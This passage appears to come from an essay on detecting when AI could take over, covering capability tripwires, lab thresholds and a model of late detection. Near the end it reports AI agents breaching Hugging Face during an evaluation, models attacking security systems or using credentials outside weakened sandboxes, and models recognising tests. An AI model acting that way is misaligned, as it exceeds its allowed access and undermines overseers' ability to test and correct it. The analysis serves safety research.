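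An uneventful release would not show whether the model was too weak to take over or was able to but did not want to. In the second case, the developer has passed the first critical try without knowing it, and may wrongly conclude that there is still room for mistakes with the next model. Carlsmith adds that relying on a model's weakness is a kind of critical try. If the developer is confident only because it believes the model could not take over, a mistake about the model's abilities may be as hard to recover from as a mistake about its goals.

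In a later essay on slowing AI development, Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next one is safe, and that people should prepare the means to slow down before they know whether they will need them. He calls this "building the brakes". It requires less certainty than a pause, because nobody has to identify the critical system first. It still carries risks, since international limits on AI could concentrate power in whoever enforces them or let authoritarian governments get ahead. He accepts that these dangers might sometimes outweigh a substantial remaining risk from AI itself.

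## Earlier markers that can be measured

People may not recognize the first model that could take over, so under most practical proposals developers watch for something easier to detect. Evaluators choose an ability they can test, set a threshold well below the dangerous level, and agree beforehand which precautions will follow when a model reaches it. This answers the recognition objection only if the ability is relevant to takeover and the tests detect it in time.

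### Tripwires and limit evaluations

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six such abilities, which he calls tripwire capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern cyberattacks. The other two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

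He looked for threats that are hard to protect against, since developers can adopt cheap protections without waiting for a tripwire. The possible damage also has to justify the expense of the protections and the benefits people lose when a useful model arrives late. His rough threshold was a realistic chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. An AI that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became very large.

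The tripwire Karnofsky describes most fully is for basic chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can match a human expert in advising someone who has a college education and some time and money, but no relevant expertise. With this advice, the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon. Today few people have the necessary expertise, and very few of them want to use it this way, but the model would give every user an expert adviser. Karnofsky thinks the damage could run to trillions of dollars, as it did with COVID-19. To prevent this, developers would have to make the model reliably refuse such requests and stop anyone from stealing its weights, and both are unsolved problems.

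Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run. The most direct experiment, which nobody should run, would ask determined novices to make and release the weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines. The limit eval replaces the weapon with a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that cannot spread between people, and concentrates on the hardest stages. If the novices with the model often succeed and do clearly better than the control group, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume that the model may well have the dangerous ability. The model might still fall short in the real world, but evaluators would have no harder test to settle the question.

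Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, so evaluators can start by testing for abilities a model needs to pass one. For example, a model that cannot answer written questions about laboratory work will not guide a novice through it. Failing the written test is therefore reassuring, but if a model passes, evaluators still need a harder test.

Karnofsky notes that "no AI risk is only about AI". The same model would be less dangerous if governments controlled the sale of synthetic DNA better. A tripwire therefore depends on the state of the world, as a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) does. But evaluators assess the state of the world when they set the tripwire's level, and afterwards they only have to test the model. They would need to revisit the level whenever the world changed.

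The tripwire for AI research is the closest to DSA. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it dramatically speeds up progress in some other way. One danger Karnofsky lists is that a company or country a few months ahead could soon have vastly more capable AI than anyone else. He mentions planning, coordination between AIs and evading oversight only as possible further tripwires, although a takeover would most directly require these abilities.

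### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, AIs that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, generals and statesmen, including predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over several years. An AI with all of these skills might still be unable to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, but it could pay somebody to do it.

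The proposal lies between a capability milestone and DSA. Like a milestone, it names specific skills, but whether an AI qualifies also depends on its situation. One commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop with hardly any money, and thought humanity would not have lost even if nobody had limited the agent's abilities. The author replied that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because it lacks the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The standard is still lower than DSA, since a company with the world's best strategists can be far from ruling the world.

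Another commenter objected that if people use AI tools to make better decisions, the best human groups will improve too, and an agent might never overtake them however powerful AI became. The author accepted this but expected AIs to be able to use most of the same tools. People would find it easier to stay ahead with improvements that AIs cannot copy, such as implants connecting their brains to computers.

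A moving standard makes sense if the danger is a takeover, but it makes the marker hard to use as a tripwire. Evaluators cannot run a five-year contest between an AI and the world's best governments each time a company trains a new model. They could test parts of the skill, such as negotiating or managing a simulated business, but would have to guess how the parts combine. The author concedes that the concept is about as vague as the older milestones and wants to make it more precise.

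### The laboratories' thresholds

AI companies already use narrower thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with a "High" capability. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on benchmarks and on expert assessments, in which Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected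 browser and operating system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For AI research, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

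Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again found that its model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the new system card's finding on AI research. He cites METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, which estimates a speedup of about 1.9 times and possibly 3. If METR's figure measures the same thing as Anthropic's, the company could be above or below a twofold threshold.

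| Threshold | What it measures | Latest finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Attacks on well-protected systems without human help | Astra has reached it | Whether defenders could recover |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Help for a novice making a known weapon | Mythos 5.1 has reached it | Whether anyone could rule the survivors |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts that new weapons require | Not reached | Whether anyone could rule the survivors |
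| Anthropic's AI research measure | A sustained doubling of the pace of development | Not reached, but disputed | Whether rivals speed up as much |

None of these thresholds measures DSA, because a model's test scores do not change with the strength of the opposition. For instance, OpenAI plans to give defenders access to Astra, which would make an attack by a similar model less likely to succeed.

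Separate thresholds can also miss a dangerous combination of abilities. Suppose a takeover requires success at hacking, persuasion and planning, and a company sets an alarm for each at an 80% success rate. A model that succeeds at hacking 95% of the time and at the other two 10% of the time sets off an alarm, but its chance of succeeding at all three is about 1%. A model that succeeds at each 60% of the time sets off no alarm, although its chance of succeeding at all three is about 22%.

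The companies can also move their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to the thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month, after Astra came close to Critical. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have done so for convenience.

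### How low to set a tripwire

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at capability level D, that capability doubles every d months, and that a developer needs w months to test a model and put its precautions in place. If development continues during that time, the tripwire T must satisfy

$$T \leq \frac{D}{2^{w/d}}$$

If capability doubles every 4 months and precautions take 6 months to put in place, capability grows about 2.8-fold before they are ready, so the tripwire has to be at about 35% of the dangerous level. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of task leading models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, capability would grow about fourfold in six months, and the tripwire would have to be at about 24%. If AI began to speed up its own development, so that the doubling time fell from 4 months to 2 halfway through the response, capability would grow 4.8-fold.

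But nobody knows D. If the best estimate is 100 but the true level could be a third of that, the tripwire also has to be a third as high, at about 12 instead of 35. If 100 turns out to be right, capability will take about twelve months to rise from the tripwire to D, so people will have taken the precautions six months earlier than necessary.

OpenAI's experience with Astra is a real example of a response time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level. With a four-month doubling time, capability would grow by only about 15% in 25 days. But OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch. Those seven months of preparation are probably a better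 guide to how long a response takes, and allowing that much time would require a first tripwire at about 30% of the dangerous level.

All these figures assume a single scale on which a higher score always means an AI is closer to takeover. METR's scale measures how long skilled people need for a task, and an AI that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as able to defeat an army. The dangerous level, D, also changes. If defences improved so fast that D doubled every 8 months, the 2.8-fold margin would shrink to about 1.7. If a government connected its weapons to an AI, D could fall in a day without any change in the model, and a margin based on capability growth would give no protection.

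### A model of late detection

Tests may also miss some of what a model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents this with a single scale of danger, y. At time t, the most capable AI has a true level yₜ that evaluators cannot see. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The paper assumes that tests give no false alarms, so the estimate can never be above the true level.

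How far below it the estimate falls depends on r(y), the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level a is

$$P(\hat{y} \leq a) = \exp\left(-\int_a^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

This is the chance that every test between a and the true level finds nothing. If sensitivity is a constant k, the average shortfall soon settles at 1/k. With k = 2 the estimate is half a unit too low on average, and with k = 0.5 it is two units too low. The bias is negative by Bova and colleagues' own formula, the average estimate minus the true level, although they call it positive. The tests therefore make AI look safer than it is.

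In their first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. When evaluators detect the crossing, they do so on average half a unit late with sensitive tests and 1.5 units late with tests a quarter as sensitive. With the less sensitive tests, they miss the crossing altogether a little under 10% of the time.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources for harder tests. The better set of tests now misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the worse set about 40%. If the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both miss it more than 80% of the time. Evaluators who put all their effort into tests above the threshold still detect the crossing late, and they see no upward trend beforehand that would give them reason to prepare.

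The margin has to be larger to cover this shortfall. If each unit of y represented one doubling of capability, an estimate two units too low would mean that the AI was four times as capable as it seemed, so a tripwire at 35% of the dangerous level would have to drop to about 9%.

Bova and colleagues also simulate companies that cut their spending on new tests as competition increases. The early tests keep the estimate accurate until AI outgrows them, and the error suddenly becomes large just past the threshold. A good record in earlier years is therefore weak evidence that the tests still work. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and much harder ones.

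They have not measured r(y) for any real set of tests. They found no straightforward way to calculate it from published evaluations by the testing organizations METR and Apollo Research, and they accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model is useful for comparing testing strategies, but it can't be used to estimate the size of today's error. An AI that hides its abilities would also make the tests least sensitive where evaluators most need them.

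### Where the tests run out

Some current tests are already too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that AI became dangerous when it could complete a project that takes a skilled person a working month, or about 160 hours. A tripwire at 35% of that level would be at 56 hours, far beyond METR's reliable range. Even a tripwire at 12%, which allows for a threefold error in the dangerous level, would be at 19 hours. Longer tasks also take longer to design and run, which increases w and lowers the tripwire further.

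In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended basing thresholds shared by all developers on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and measuring it does not require ever harder tasks. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold.

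InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", so Bostrom's objection to IQ scores for machines also applies to it.

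OpenAI proposes that a developer would have to show it can still monitor its models before passing the first threshold. This condition is more closely related to the danger, because monitoring affects whether people would notice a mistake in time to correct it. OpenAI also proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as human abilities grow. Like DSA, this standard is relative, but it compares AI with people in general, regardless of whether an AI has rivals.

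### Warnings from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. InfoCom reports that an OpenAI agent also gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", and raised the rating to "low" after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

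As far as anyone can tell, these agents were nowhere near able to take over the world. AI systems can therefore show warning signs well below DSA. In this case, OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks and tightening its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as the two developments that made this work more urgent.

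The incident did not involve Astra, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, so the highest tripwire gave no warning. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for High models before deployment, but the agents did their damage during an evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the damage. Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, because evaluators have to let the model use them.

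OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned work. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is an improvement, but OpenAI already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for and had trained Astra to respect such restrictions. The result is weaker evidence that Astra would avoid kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen yet.

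Anthropic's models have improved in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers around a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the barriers in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did. Some of the decline may therefore come from the model recognizing the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

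Careless or overeager AIs leave traces when they break rules to finish a task, so these incidents are better evidence about them than about patient AIs.

### False alarms and late alarms

A tripwire set very low will produce many false alarms, and these have drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

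Under a simple rule, a precaution that works is worth taking when the probability of the danger exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. If a delay costs $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is 0.5%, so the delay would be worthwhile even if 99 out of 100 alarms were false. A permanent takeover would be worse than any loss of money, which lowers the threshold further.

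Taken literally, the rule would justify stopping for almost any alarm, but C includes more than money, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety, though no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and a rival whose capability doubles every four months would improve by about 27% in that time.

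Shared thresholds would reduce this disadvantage, because every developer would have to stop at the same point. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its proposal. It paused its most capable models in September without knowing whether competitors followed comparable standards. But a company will trust the arrangement only if someone can check its rivals' measurements, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

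Developers can also match their precautions to the strength of the evidence. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. If further tests had shown that Astra was well below the threshold, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on some projects. Waiting for certainty would have left a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for most of August.

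Some precautions do not depend on a warning sign. Anthropic now bars each new leading model from research on building more capable AI for the first 14 days after its training, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, though the model may still do safety research. The delay applies whether or not the model is dangerous, and gives evaluators time to examine it before it can help build its successor.
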